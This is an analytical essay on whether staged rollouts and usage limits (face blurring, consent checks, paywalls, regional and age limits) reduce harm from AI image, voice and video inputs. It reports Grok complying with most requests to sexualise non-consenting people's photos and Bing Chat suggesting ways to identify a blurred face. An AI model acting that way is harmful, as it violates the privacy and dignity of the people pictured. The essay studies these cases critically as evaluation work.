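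OpenAI gradually gave more people access to GPT-4's image input. *Be My Eyes*, an OpenAI article promoting its partnership with the organization of that name, dates the first tests to early February 2023, about seven and a half months before the broad release.

With GPT-4o, OpenAI delayed entire types of input. In May 2024 it promised subscribers an early version of the new voice feature "in the coming weeks", but only a limited group of them had received it eleven weeks later. Live video came nearly seven months after OpenAI first showed it, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT mobile apps now support video and screensharing in Advanced Voice mode*. OpenAI also released video in stages. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT gets screensharing and real-time video analysis, rivaling Gemini 2* reported that business and university customers would wait until January, and that users in the EU, Switzerland, Iceland,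 Norway and Liechtenstein would not get access.

GPT-Live was different because OpenAI began rolling out its new form of voice conversation to ChatGPT users worldwide on the first day. It held back video, screen sharing, plugins and developer access. *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (McNeal, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that voice use has nearly doubled since the launch. If use doubles, the rate of harm must halve to keep exposure the same. Judging by its scores on real users' prompts, GPT-Live-1 may have halved the rate for illicit requests but not for emotional reliance.

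In late November 2026, nearly five months after OpenAI promised video "soon", its *ChatGPT Voice* help page stated that GPT-Live still supported neither video nor screen sharing. OpenAI has given no date, according to InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026). OpenAI's *Using voice* describes one partial exception, a setting in the Mac app that lets a user say "Take a look at this" and share the window in front of them. That shares much less than a continuous view of the whole screen.

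The plugins arrived with a safeguard for voice. If an action needs approval, the user must give it on the screen, so a television or a child in the room can't approve a purchase by saying "yes". OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the eleven weeks between the launch and the plugins to design this rule.

On July 31, 2026, OpenAI announced another safeguard for GPT-Live, a SynthID watermark on supported audio. GPT-Live had already been public for 23 days, and recordings from those days presumably carry no watermark.

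### Two ways a delay can reduce harm

A staged rollout can reduce exposure in two ways. Fewer people use the input during the delay, and the rate of harm may be lower after it because the developer has found and fixed some faults. The Be My Eyes figures show how different these effects are.

In September 2023 the 16,000 testers in the Be My Eyes pilot requested 25,000 descriptions a day, or about 1.56 each. Be My Eyes had 500,000 blind and low-vision users. At the testers' rate, they would have requested about 781,000 a day. This estimate is probably too high, because people who join a pilot tend to be unusually keen.

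Suppose, for illustration, that one description in 1,000 contains a harmful error, such as a wrong dose read from a medicine bottle.

| | 16,000 testers | 500,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions per day | 25,000 | 781,000 |
| Harmful errors per day | 25 | 781 |
| Harmful errors in 30 days | 750 | 23,400 |

A 30-day pilot therefore prevents about 22,700 harmful errors compared with an immediate full release. It does so by withholding about 22.7 million descriptions, nearly all of them harmless and many useful. Any delay has this effect, even if the developer learns nothing from it. Once everyone has access, harmful errors rise to 781 a day unless the error rate has fallen.

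Suppose instead that the pilot leads to fixes that halve the error rate. After full release, about 390 errors still occur each day, and the fixes prevent another 390. After 58 days the fixes have prevented as many errors as the delay did, and after a year they have prevented more than 140,000.

It would be wrong to credit the rollout with all of those, because OpenAI might have made the same fixes after a full release, perhaps even sooner, since more users report more faults. If OpenAI had halved the rate ten days after a full release, users would have met about 15,600 harmful errors in the first month, compared with 750 in the pilot. From the second month on, the two approaches would be equal. The pilot's advantage is that few people meet a fault before the developer fixes it. That advantage continues after the fixes only if the pilot leads to some that the developer would not otherwise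 have made, for example because a product that millions of people depend on is harder to change.

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an October 3, 2025 update to the default ChatGPT model, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced the responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards for users in distress by 65 to 80%. The update didn't involve a new type of input, but it shows that a developer can sharply reduce a harm rate after a full release, without a staged rollout.

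GPT-5 had been public for about eight weeks by then, and distressed users had been getting the worse responses that whole time. Releasing GPT-5 to 1% of users first would have spared the other 99% those responses, though they would have kept using an older model with its own faults.

### What OpenAI learned from its image trials

The Be My Eyes pilot was most informative about ordinary mistakes. Testers found errors caused by the app's design and OpenAI's rules as well as by the model. Over the months, they reported that the model got better at reading printed text and gave more detailed descriptions. These impressions are encouraging, but a tester who has learned to take sharper photographs will also get better descriptions.

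The pilot may also have changed how Be My Eyes presented the feature. In the early promotional article, the company's chief technology officer, Jesper Hvirring Henriksen, suggested that GPT-4 could recognise an object on the ground as a tripping hazard. The article also described a user who had navigated a railway system using point-by-point directions from the app. By September 2023, Be My Eyes was warning people not to rely on the feature when crossing the street, and never to use it in place of a white cane or guide dog. These warnings are much more cautious than the article about using the feature to get around, though they don't contradict the railway story.

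OpenAI learned more about what people ask from its separate developer trial, which it calls an alpha. More than 1,000 testers took part over three months. OpenAI examined samples of the traffic from July and August 2023, looking in particular for requests to identify people, give medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs. In 20% of the sampled prompts, users asked for a general explanation or description of an image, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?"

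Red teamers can easily think to ask "who is this?", but they can't tell a developer how often ordinary people will ask it, and exposure depends heavily on that frequency. If a model mishandles 2% of requests to name a stranger, a developer with a million users needs to know whether those users make ten such requests a day in total or 10,000. The developer can't work this out from the published 20%, which combines questions about people with harmless ones about objects and places.

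The sampled prompts also included requests to diagnose a condition, recommend a treatment or advise on taking medication. OpenAI looked especially closely at pictures of children and at guesses about people's health. It used the findings to refine its tests, its models and the safeguards around them. Of the three launches, this one provides the best evidence that a staged rollout led to changes before the broad release, although OpenAI doesn't report how much the changes reduced harm.

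### What a small trial is likely to miss

Rare errors may never occur in a small trial. The first 200 or so Be My Eyes testers took part for about 140 days. If they requested descriptions as often as the later group, they received around 44,000. An error that affects one description in 100,000 would have had about a 65% chance of never occurring among them. With 500,000 users, the same error would occur nearly eight times a day.

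Blind testers may also have no way to tell that a description is wrong. The person who complained about an invented menu item may have discovered the error by trying to order it, but a tester who is told the wrong colour of a shirt may never find out. Testers therefore almost certainly reported fewer errors than they received. Be My Eyes already had sighted volunteers, so it could have asked some of them to check a random sample of descriptions, with the users' permission.

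Small trials are even worse at revealing deliberate abuse. If one user in 10,000 would upload an illegal image, a random group of 1,000 people has less than a 10% chance of including such a person. Testers aren't a random group, though, because someone who plans to commit a crime has good reason to avoid a trial that the developer is watching closely and can wait for the public release. So it isn't surprising that OpenAI described the role-play based on abuse images as a new pattern in 2025, two years after its trials of image input.

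Short trials also miss slow changes such as growing emotional reliance. OpenAI will monitor GPT-Live for these over the long term, but only after everyone has access. It keeps audio and video clips from GPT-Live and Advanced Voice Mode for only 30 days, so by the time a change in someone's behaviour becomes obvious, staff may have transcripts of the early conversations but no recordings.

A trial also tests only the current version of a product. The 2023 trials could not have shown how well OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models would identify where photographs were taken. GPT-Live changes even faster. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date the arrival of plugins to September 23, 2026 and that of GPT-Live-1.1 to October 15, 22 days later. A developer that relies on staged rollouts would need to repeat them for important updates.

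### What the GPT-2 release measured

The debate about staged release began with GPT-2, a model that only wrote text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version, partly because the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In a report that year, Irene Solaiman and her colleagues at OpenAI argued that the intervals gave researchers time to study each version before the next came out.

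One result did influence the decision. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August and 6.07 for the one released in May. OpenAI took the small increase over the August version as a reason to release the full model. The staged release therefore produced a useful measurement of how much more credible the next version's text would be, but not of how much harm was prevented.

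In November OpenAI also reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the staged release worked, but it could equally mean that the model was never very dangerous or that nobody detected the misuse. Without a similar model that was released all at once for comparison, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

GPT-2 also differs from the voice and image launches because OpenAI let people download the model, and nobody can recall or repair a downloaded copy. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once or temporarily turn off camera input. This makes caution before release more valuable for downloadable models and learning from use more valuable for hosted ones.

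A developer with a hosted product could measure the effect of a new input by choosing at random who gets it first. If 5% of subscribers received live video in January and the others in March, the developer could compare the two groups in February. The groups would be alike at the start, so a difference in complaints, account bans or time spent with the product would very probably come from the video. The developer wouldn't need to withhold the feature from anyone for longer than it already does. This would not work with volunteers, because people who ask for early access differ from people who don't.

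Developers can also measure whether a pilot has lowered the error rate. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from one harmful error in 1,000 descriptions to one in 2,000, OpenAI would have needed to check about 47,000 descriptions from each of the early and later versions. Be My Eyes traffic in September 2023 was 25,000 descriptions a day, so each set amounts to less than two days of traffic. If each check took a minute, checking both sets would take about 1,570 hours, or roughly one person's working year, which is a small expense for a company preparing a worldwide launch.

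### The people who stay on the older model

People may still have another way to use an input that a developer withholds. In July 2026, for example, a ChatGPT subscriber could still show the assistant a broken boiler over live video in Advanced Voice Mode. Advanced Voice Mode scored lower than GPT-Live-1 in 11 of the 14 comparisons that OpenAI published, though OpenAI had built the tests around the weaknesses of Advanced Voice Mode.

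The effect of withholding an input depends on where people go instead. Suppose a developer withholds N uses of a new input, and a share s of them moves to a substitute. If r is the rate of harm per use on the new input and q is the rate on the substitute, then, for harms of equal severity:

harm avoided = N × (r − s × q)

If nobody uses a substitute, s is 0 and the developer avoids all the harm. If everyone does, s is 1, and the delay helps only if the new input would have been more dangerous than the substitute. For people who really wanted live video, s was probably close to 1, because the older mode was already in the same app.

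Whether the delay protected users depends on the kind of harm. If someone mentions suicide during a video call, most of the danger is in what they say, and GPT-Live-1 would probably respond better. Advanced Voice Mode may be safer for risks that come from the camera, since OpenAI's red teamers tested an early version of it with live video in 2024 and OpenAI has reported no comparable tests of GPT-Live. OpenAI could reduce the harm from the delay by adding GPT-Live's newer safeguards, such as the ability to end a dangerous call, to video calls on the older model.

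The group affected is fairly small. McNeal reports OpenAI's claim that nearly everyone who uses voice in ChatGPT now uses GPT-Live. This fits the finding in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* that human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to its predecessor 75.7% of the time. Developers also had to wait, because until September the voice model OpenAI offered them was GPT-Realtime-2, from May.

OpenAI plans to retire Advanced Voice Mode as a general option on December 11, 2026, but according to McNeal, live video and screen sharing will keep running on it until GPT-Live can handle them. From that date, the older model will mainly serve people who use these two inputs, which reveal the most about their surroundings.

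Old versions can also be hard to remove. OpenAI planned to retire Standard, its original cascaded voice mode, in September 2025. Users objected, and some valued its "calm, grounded, and safe" sound, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode*. OpenAI cancelled the plan a day after the mode was due to disappear, and InternetUA reports that OpenAI will now retire both Standard and Advanced in December 2026. OpenAI therefore had to keep an extra voice system safe for more than a year. People who move from Standard to GPT-Live will also lose a text filter that can check a whole reply before they hear it.

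### When a rival already offers the input

A common objection to staged rollouts is that people will get the withheld input from another company or a downloadable model. The dates show that this objection was stronger for some launches than for others.

Staging a rollout does less to reduce exposure if people can get the same capability elsewhere, and this argument was fairly strong for image input by the middle of 2023. In April, researchers released LLaVA, a downloadable model that could answer questions about pictures. In July, Google added image input to Bard, and Microsoft added it to Bing Chat using OpenAI's own GPT-4. By August, someone who wanted a chatbot to describe a photograph had several choices, and OpenAI's broad release did not come until September.

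For live video in 2024, the objection was much weaker. Willison notes in *OpenAI*, a post on his software blog, that Google demonstrated live video with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a Wednesday and OpenAI shipped its equivalent the next day. Google had therefore not offered the public a comparable service for almost all of OpenAI's seven-month delay. Competition could at most have affected OpenAI's choice of release date, because the feature came out on the sixth of twelve planned days of announcements and could not have been built in a day.

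An earlier release from another developer may be a poor substitute. In September 2024 the French laboratory Kyutai released Moshi, a full-duplex voice model that anyone could download. GPT-Live came out almost two years later and was far more capable. A person who wanted help with a tax question by voice would have gained little from Moshi, so few ordinary ChatGPT users probably switched to it. By 2026 the alternatives were better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live handles voice and video together, so it is a realistic choice for someone waiting for video in GPT-Live.

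Defenders of staged rollouts can reply that a delay still protects the developer's own users, most of whom won't look for an alternative. The formula shows when this is right. Suppose a company delays an input feature that would have been used a million times and caused harm ten times, and a rival's version causes harm twice as often per use. If 20% of the uses move to the rival, the company avoids ten harmful outcomes and the rival adds four, so the delay prevents six overall. If 60% move, the rival adds twelve, so the delay adds two harmful outcomes overall.

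When a developer delays a feature, probably few of the people at risk of accidental harm switch to another product. Someone who would have photographed a mushroom and asked whether it was edible is unlikely to install a different app to ask. Blind people had a stronger reason to look for another tool, but Be My Eyes could also connect them to a sighted volunteer, who might well have been safer than GPT-4 was in 2023.

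When one company delays a feature, people who intend harm are probably much more likely than other users to switch to another product. A man determined to find a former partner from a photograph will try several products, so one company's delay may hold him up for only an evening. If he uses a downloadable model on his own computer, no company can see the request, refuse it or close his account.

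## Whether limits on who may use an input, and for what, reduce exposure

Unlike a staged rollout, which ends when everyone has the new input, a lasting limit can keep reducing exposure for years. But people also have years to find a way around it, and meanwhile some users go without a benefit. Developers have limited inputs by purpose, content, payment, region and age. The most informative case is Grok, xAI's chatbot, because journalists and researchers measured its sexualised images before and after X restricted them in January 2026.

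### Naming people in photographs

In 2023, OpenAI blurred faces in images to stop GPT-4 from identifying people. This also kept the model from describing faces, so blind users lost descriptions that had nothing to do with identity. Be My Eyes wrote in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that the blurring made it hard for blind users to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. It also warned that the app might refuse to process some pictures of people.

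Be My Eyes wanted an exception for describing faces. It said it was not asking for identification, which raised legal issues that would take longer to resolve. Later that month, OpenAI planned to let the app describe faces without naming anyone.

Blurring faces is hard to get around with a jailbreak because the model never receives the face. For the broad release, OpenAI instead trained the model to refuse to identify people. The model keeps the ability to recognise them, but users can ask harmless questions about the same photograph. In OpenAI's own tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people.

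Neither method stops people from using another service. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred a face, then offered tips on finding the person through Google Images, social media or a reverse image search. The students who identified strangers through camera glasses also relied on a separate face-search service. A ban on naming people is therefore probably more effective at stopping someone who is idly curious than a determined stalker.

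The companies' written rules now cover more than naming people. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, ban facial recognition databases built without people's consent, and ban inferring sensitive traits from biometric data (measurements of someone's face, voice or body). Anthropic tells developers that Claude will refuse to name people in images, though it can describe them. Google's generative AI policy is more general, and bans tracking people without their consent or using their biometric data without legally required consent.

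### Uploading pictures of real people

A video generator can use a single photograph to put someone into a scene that never happened, so developers have limited what users may upload. Three of them chose quite different rules.

OpenAI began with strict limits on input to its video generator Sora 2. At launch in September 2025, the company blocked all video uploads and restricted photographs of realistic-looking people, according to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). Real people could appear only through a "cameo", a stored likeness that its owner had agreed to let others use.

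OpenAI also tested its content filters on thousands of prompts written to get past them. The filters stopped 98.4% of nude or sexual videos that used someone's likeness, and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless ones. These figures don't measure how well the consent rule worked.

A consent check can work as designed and still allow uses that the person did not foresee. In one early case, the journalist Katie Notopoulos let anyone use her cameo, and a stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's whole profile consisted of such videos, which Notopoulos recognised as fetish content. Willison, in *Sora might have a ’pervert’ problem on its hands*, doubts that any classifier could recognise every fetish.

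OpenAI later loosened the rule. By March 2026, users could upload photographs of family and friends if they attested that the people shown had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos, and the strictest to pictures of children. But an attestation is much weaker evidence of consent than a cameo, because it comes from the person uploading the picture, not the person shown, and a man who wants to humiliate a former partner can lie. OpenAI closed Sora on April 26, which left little time to learn whether the stricter filters made up for the weaker evidence of consent.

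In February 2026, Pan Tianhong, who founded the tech media outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photograph of his face to Seedance 2.0, a video model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The model produced speech that sounded almost exactly like him, and ByteDance suspended the feature, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). The model may have learned his voice from his public videos. A rule against uploading other people's voices would not have prevented this, because Pan uploaded only a photograph.

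Soon afterwards, Sixth Tone reported that a staff member at Jimeng, ByteDance's video service, had told Chinese media that Seedance would restrict reference material showing real people. The version in ByteDance's editing app CapCut blocks input images with real faces, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

Developers can now use real faces in Seedance if the person shown takes part. According to apiyi, a company that resells access to the model, Seedance rejects ordinary uploads of realistic faces. For legitimate use of a real face, apiyi's instructions have the actor open a link on their own phone, log in to their own account and pass a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. The consent therefore comes from the person in the picture. AI-generated faces have a separate route, which would be an obvious place to test this limit because someone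 could submit a real photograph and claim that the person doesn't exist.

Google allows more. Its video model Gemini Omni accepts photographs of people, but the developer documentation for version 1.1 excludes "certain recognizable people". The documentation also rules out editing voices and adding dialogue to an uploaded video in which someone is talking, so the limit on altering speech that Google announced in May was still in place. Version 1.2, whose model card Google DeepMind updated in November 2026, may have different limits.

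These rules protect famous people and existing recordings better than they protect private individuals. As written, they don't stop a user from turning a neighbour's photograph into a new video with invented speech, although Google's other filters might. Users who want to appear in their own videos must record themselves speaking a series of numbers before Google lets them create an avatar, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. Making such a recording with someone else's face is much harder than uploading their photograph.

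Upload filters also block harmless work. In *Omni video editing instantly rejects harmless prompts in Flow and Gemini app*, a user complains that Google's system rejected a request to give an ordinary video a green tint. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, and the user suspected a known bug. Of the three companies, only OpenAI published a rate of false blocks, and that rate came from a test rather than from actual use.

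### Making Grok's image editing a paid feature

In December 2025 xAI let Grok edit images on X. Anyone could tag it under a photograph and ask for a change, and Grok posted the result in the same public thread. A user who wanted to humiliate someone no longer had to find a special program, upload a picture and publish the result separately.

Sexualised requests surged from December 31, after Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women, or about 200,000 a day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, found that 65% of a sample of 20,000 images were sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Engadget's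 *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the center's estimate doesn't separate edits of real photographs from pictures of invented people.

On January 9, X limited image requests to paying subscribers. Payment could deter abuse because a subscriber usually gives a name and card details, and because many people won't pay to make a cruel joke. But people who do pay can still make the same requests, and X earns money from their subscriptions.

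Early reports partly supported both views. A news story carried by LexisNexis (2026) described a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes. *X Didn't Fix Grok's 'Undressing' Problem* reported that people were still using Grok to undress women on X, and cited experts who called the new rule the "monetization of abuse". The separate Grok app still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

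Five days later X announced a technical block meant to stop the Grok account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The block also applied to subscribers. TechSpot (2026) noted reports that it was easy to bypass.

Two later checks help show what changed. In the first, reported in Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, nine Reuters reporters sent the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. In the second, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied about 50,000 public conversations in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged likely sexualised images of real people, and a person then reviewed each one.

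| Period | Limits on X | What outsiders measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine days around New Year | None | All images posted by Grok's account | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| January 14–16 | Subscribers only, plus the new block | Reporters' requests to the chatbot | Grok complied with 45 of 55 |
| January 27–28 | Same | Reporters' requests to the chatbot | Grok complied with 29 of 43 |
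| February 19–March 27 | Same | Public conversations with a Grok image | About 3% were sexualised images of real people, made on request |

The fall from 41% to 3% exaggerates any improvement, because the two figures count different things. The first includes any sexualised image of a woman, while the second includes only cases in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. If a tenth of the sexualised images from the New Year period met that stricter definition, the comparable starting rate would be about 4%. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the limits and say they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell.

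Exposure on X very probably fell anyway, because it also depends on the number of images. The Reuters reporters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing "the same flood", and excluding non-paying users presumably removed a lot of requests.

It is much harder to tell which limit was responsible. The paywall and the technical block came only five days apart. Governments were also opening investigations at the time, and the fashion for bikini pictures may have been fading anyway. X could largely settle the question by publishing daily counts of images and of sexualised requests. But it refused Fontana and colleagues' request for data in late 2025, so they collected public conversations through ten accounts created for the purpose.

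The technical block may have been too narrow. X's announcement mentioned bikinis, and in the later study only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved changing someone's clothes to swimwear. Changes to a sexualised outfit of any kind, from a bikini to a bunny suit, appeared in 54.1%, and requests to remove clothing or show more of the body appeared in 42.2%. These figures fit a block that caught the word "bikini" while users chose other outfits, but without the same breakdown for early January, that is only a plausible guess.

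Many of the requests would also look innocent alone. A user might ask Grok to shorten a hem, open two buttons or make a dress transparent, one step at a time. As with the photograph of cleaning products, a filter has to assess the picture and the words together, but here it also has to consider the earlier edits.

### Where the abuse went

The limits on Grok's public account did not extend to the chatbot. The reporters told Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented, and often that they were vulnerable or that the pictures would be used to degrade them. Grok still complied with 82% of requests in the first round and 67% in the second. With so few requests, chance could explain the difference between rounds. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3.

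Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported that a think tank found in a mid-January analysis that most of the Grok user content it examined showed nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence of abuse because Grok had a "spicy mode" for adult content and some of the people shown may have been invented.

Moving the abuse from a public thread to a private chat still reduces harm somewhat, because the victim's followers don't see the picture unless the user posts it. But a user can share a picture in seconds, and the scenarios the reporters invented included sharing the pictures around an office.

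People can also move to another site. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) studied spring 2025, when a large deepfake pornography site closed and the US House of Representatives passed a bill against such images. Posts in a 4chan forum where people request sexual images rose well above the level their statistical comparison predicted. The effect was the largest of the ten they compared, but that would happen by chance one time in ten, and 4chan had been offline for part of April. The study suggests that some demand moves when a supplier disappears, but it doesn't show how many Grok users moved elsewhere.

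The paywall also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Someone without a subscription could no longer ask Grok on X to repair a scratched photograph of a grandparent. About 97% of the image conversations in the later sample were not confirmed as abuse, so a limit on all image requests mostly affects harmless ones.

### Withholding an input from a region

A regional limit may reflect legal concerns more than safety risks. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, withheld the image-reading versions from people and companies based in the EU, but not the text-only versions.

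The same licence let Europeans use products that companies elsewhere had built with the image models. The company would probably not have made that exception if it had been worried that image input would harm Europeans. The limit instead affected European developers and researchers, who could not legally build with the models. Because anyone can copy a downloadable model, the limit depended largely on people obeying the licence.

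Google limits the editing of uploaded videos in Gemini Omni by region. It began offering the feature in India on May 28, 2026, according to Jetstream's *Gemini Omni Now Supports Video Editing in India* (2026). The feature later reached other countries, but the developer documentation for version 1.1 still excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Users there can still edit videos the model has made. Google doesn't give a reason, but this exception suggests its concern is footage of real people.

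Blocking a feature for users in the EU reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but it doesn't protect people in the EU from users elsewhere. Someone outside the EU can still upload a video of a colleague in Paris. To protect people in the EU from misuse, a developer would have to restrict what anyone may do with footage of a real person.

The EU's rules depend partly on the kind of input. Since February 2025 the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Typed words are not biometric data, so the ban does not cover an employer who uses software to judge from emails whether staff are angry. An employer who does the same with their voices on the phone may be breaking the law.

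The Act also bans systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation, and systems that build face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately. Under the EU's data protection law, a photograph becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that makes it possible to identify someone. This supports the distinction Be My Eyes made in 2023, because software can describe a smile without identifying anyone.

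Legal caution can still make people safer. These laws exist to protect people, and a company that delays a feature to comply may find real problems. But the length of a regional delay is poor evidence of how dangerous an input is, because the company might be fixing a fault or waiting for a lawyer's opinion. OpenAI's delay of audio in 2024 was poor evidence for the same reason.

### Limits by age

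Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can switch off voice on the teenager's account. This limit works only if the parents know about it and the teenager doesn't get around it by opening a second account or using another company's app.

Given the results of the OpenAI and MIT trial, it is also uncertain whether switching off voice would reduce attachment. The drawback is clearer, since a teenager with dyslexia may find speaking much easier than typing. A parent worried about attachment might do better to limit heavy use instead.

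Sora 2 had automatic limits as well as parental controls. OpenAI applied stricter filters to users it believed were under 18, and to users of any age when software detected a possible child in a picture they uploaded. The age-based limit protects children who use the product, while the limit on uploads protects the child in the picture, who may not know the product exists. A parental switch for voice protects only the user.

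Software that guesses users' ages will miss some minors and mistake some adults for minors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a million users are under 18, and that the software detects 90% of them but misjudges 5% of adults. It would restrict 45,000 minors, miss 5,000, and wrongly restrict 47,500 adults. More than half of the restricted users would be adults, so the developer would need a way for them to prove their age, and many may not want to give a chatbot company an identity document.

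### Different limits for apps and developers

The same model can have different limits depending on how people reach it. A developer interface lets other companies build the model into their own products, so a limit that exists only in the original app doesn't protect those companies' users.

| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, October 2025 | Real people only through cameos | No real people, and no input images with human faces |
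| Seedance 2.0 | CapCut blocks images with real faces | Real faces allowed after a liveness check |
| Gemini Omni | No edits of uploaded videos in the EEA, Switzerland, the UK and some US states | The same countries, but no US states listed |
| GPT-Live | Preset voices | A wider choice of voices, and custom ones on request |

The rule for Sora 2 comes from *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025), a notice from a platform that used the developer interface. OpenAI was stricter with developers, perhaps because it could manage consent for cameos in its own app but not in theirs. ByteDance was more lenient with developers, giving them a way to prove consent that CapCut apparently lacked.

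Google mentions the US states only on the app's help page, *Generate videos with Gemini Apps*, and doesn't name them. Some states, including Illinois and Texas, have their own biometric privacy laws, which may be the reason for the restriction. If the developer interface works in the restricted states, a resident could use another company's product built on it to do what Google's app blocks.

In September 2026, OpenAI expanded the small set of voices available to developers to include more accents, dialects and languages. Businesses can also set the tone, pace and conversational style in their instructions to GPT-Live-1. Customers who want a custom voice must contact OpenAI's sales staff and be eligible, but the announcement doesn't list the eligibility criteria.

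Limiting custom voices is a sensible protection against impersonation. It does less to prevent emotional reliance, because a business could make a preset voice sound very affectionate. The model also works over the telephone, so someone who calls a restaurant may talk to a voice whose manner the restaurant chose. That person has no settings menu and may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms.

### Which limits held

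The best evidence that a limit can hold comes from Grok's competitors. The Reuters reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time, without needing a paywall. This shows that a company can stop abuse attempted through plain requests, the kind that millions of people could carry out on X. The reporters did not try elaborate jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show whether these models would withstand a skilled attacker.

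The difference between Grok's public account and its chatbot suggests that a limit has to apply wherever people can reach the model. X reduced the most visible abuse, but the chatbot still accepted most of the reporters' requests two weeks later. A refusal trained into the model would normally apply in both places, while a rule attached to one account or app has to be rebuilt for every other product.

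Consent checks are probably stronger when the person in the picture has to take part. A liveness check or a recording of spoken numbers is hard for a stranger to fake, whereas a stranger could get past Sora's later attestation just by making a false statement. This judgement is based on how the checks work, because none of the companies has published how often people get past them. Outsiders could measure this by having volunteers try to create videos of each other without permission.

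A payment requirement needs to be backed by enforcement. Fontana and colleagues found that 839 users were responsible for the 1,526 confirmed cases, and that nine of them accounted for 20.3%, or about 310 cases. Because X had limited image requests to subscribers, these users were presumably paying customers whose accounts it could identify. Closing those nine accounts early might have prevented up to a fifth of the abuse in the sample while affecting almost no one else, though some of the nine would probably have opened new accounts.

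A limit is also easier to keep in place if it blocks little besides the harm. OpenAI's blurring of faces was very secure, but it took so much away from blind users that the company began designing an exception within months. A rule against naming strangers takes less away from those users and has lasted longer, even though a determined person can get the name elsewhere.
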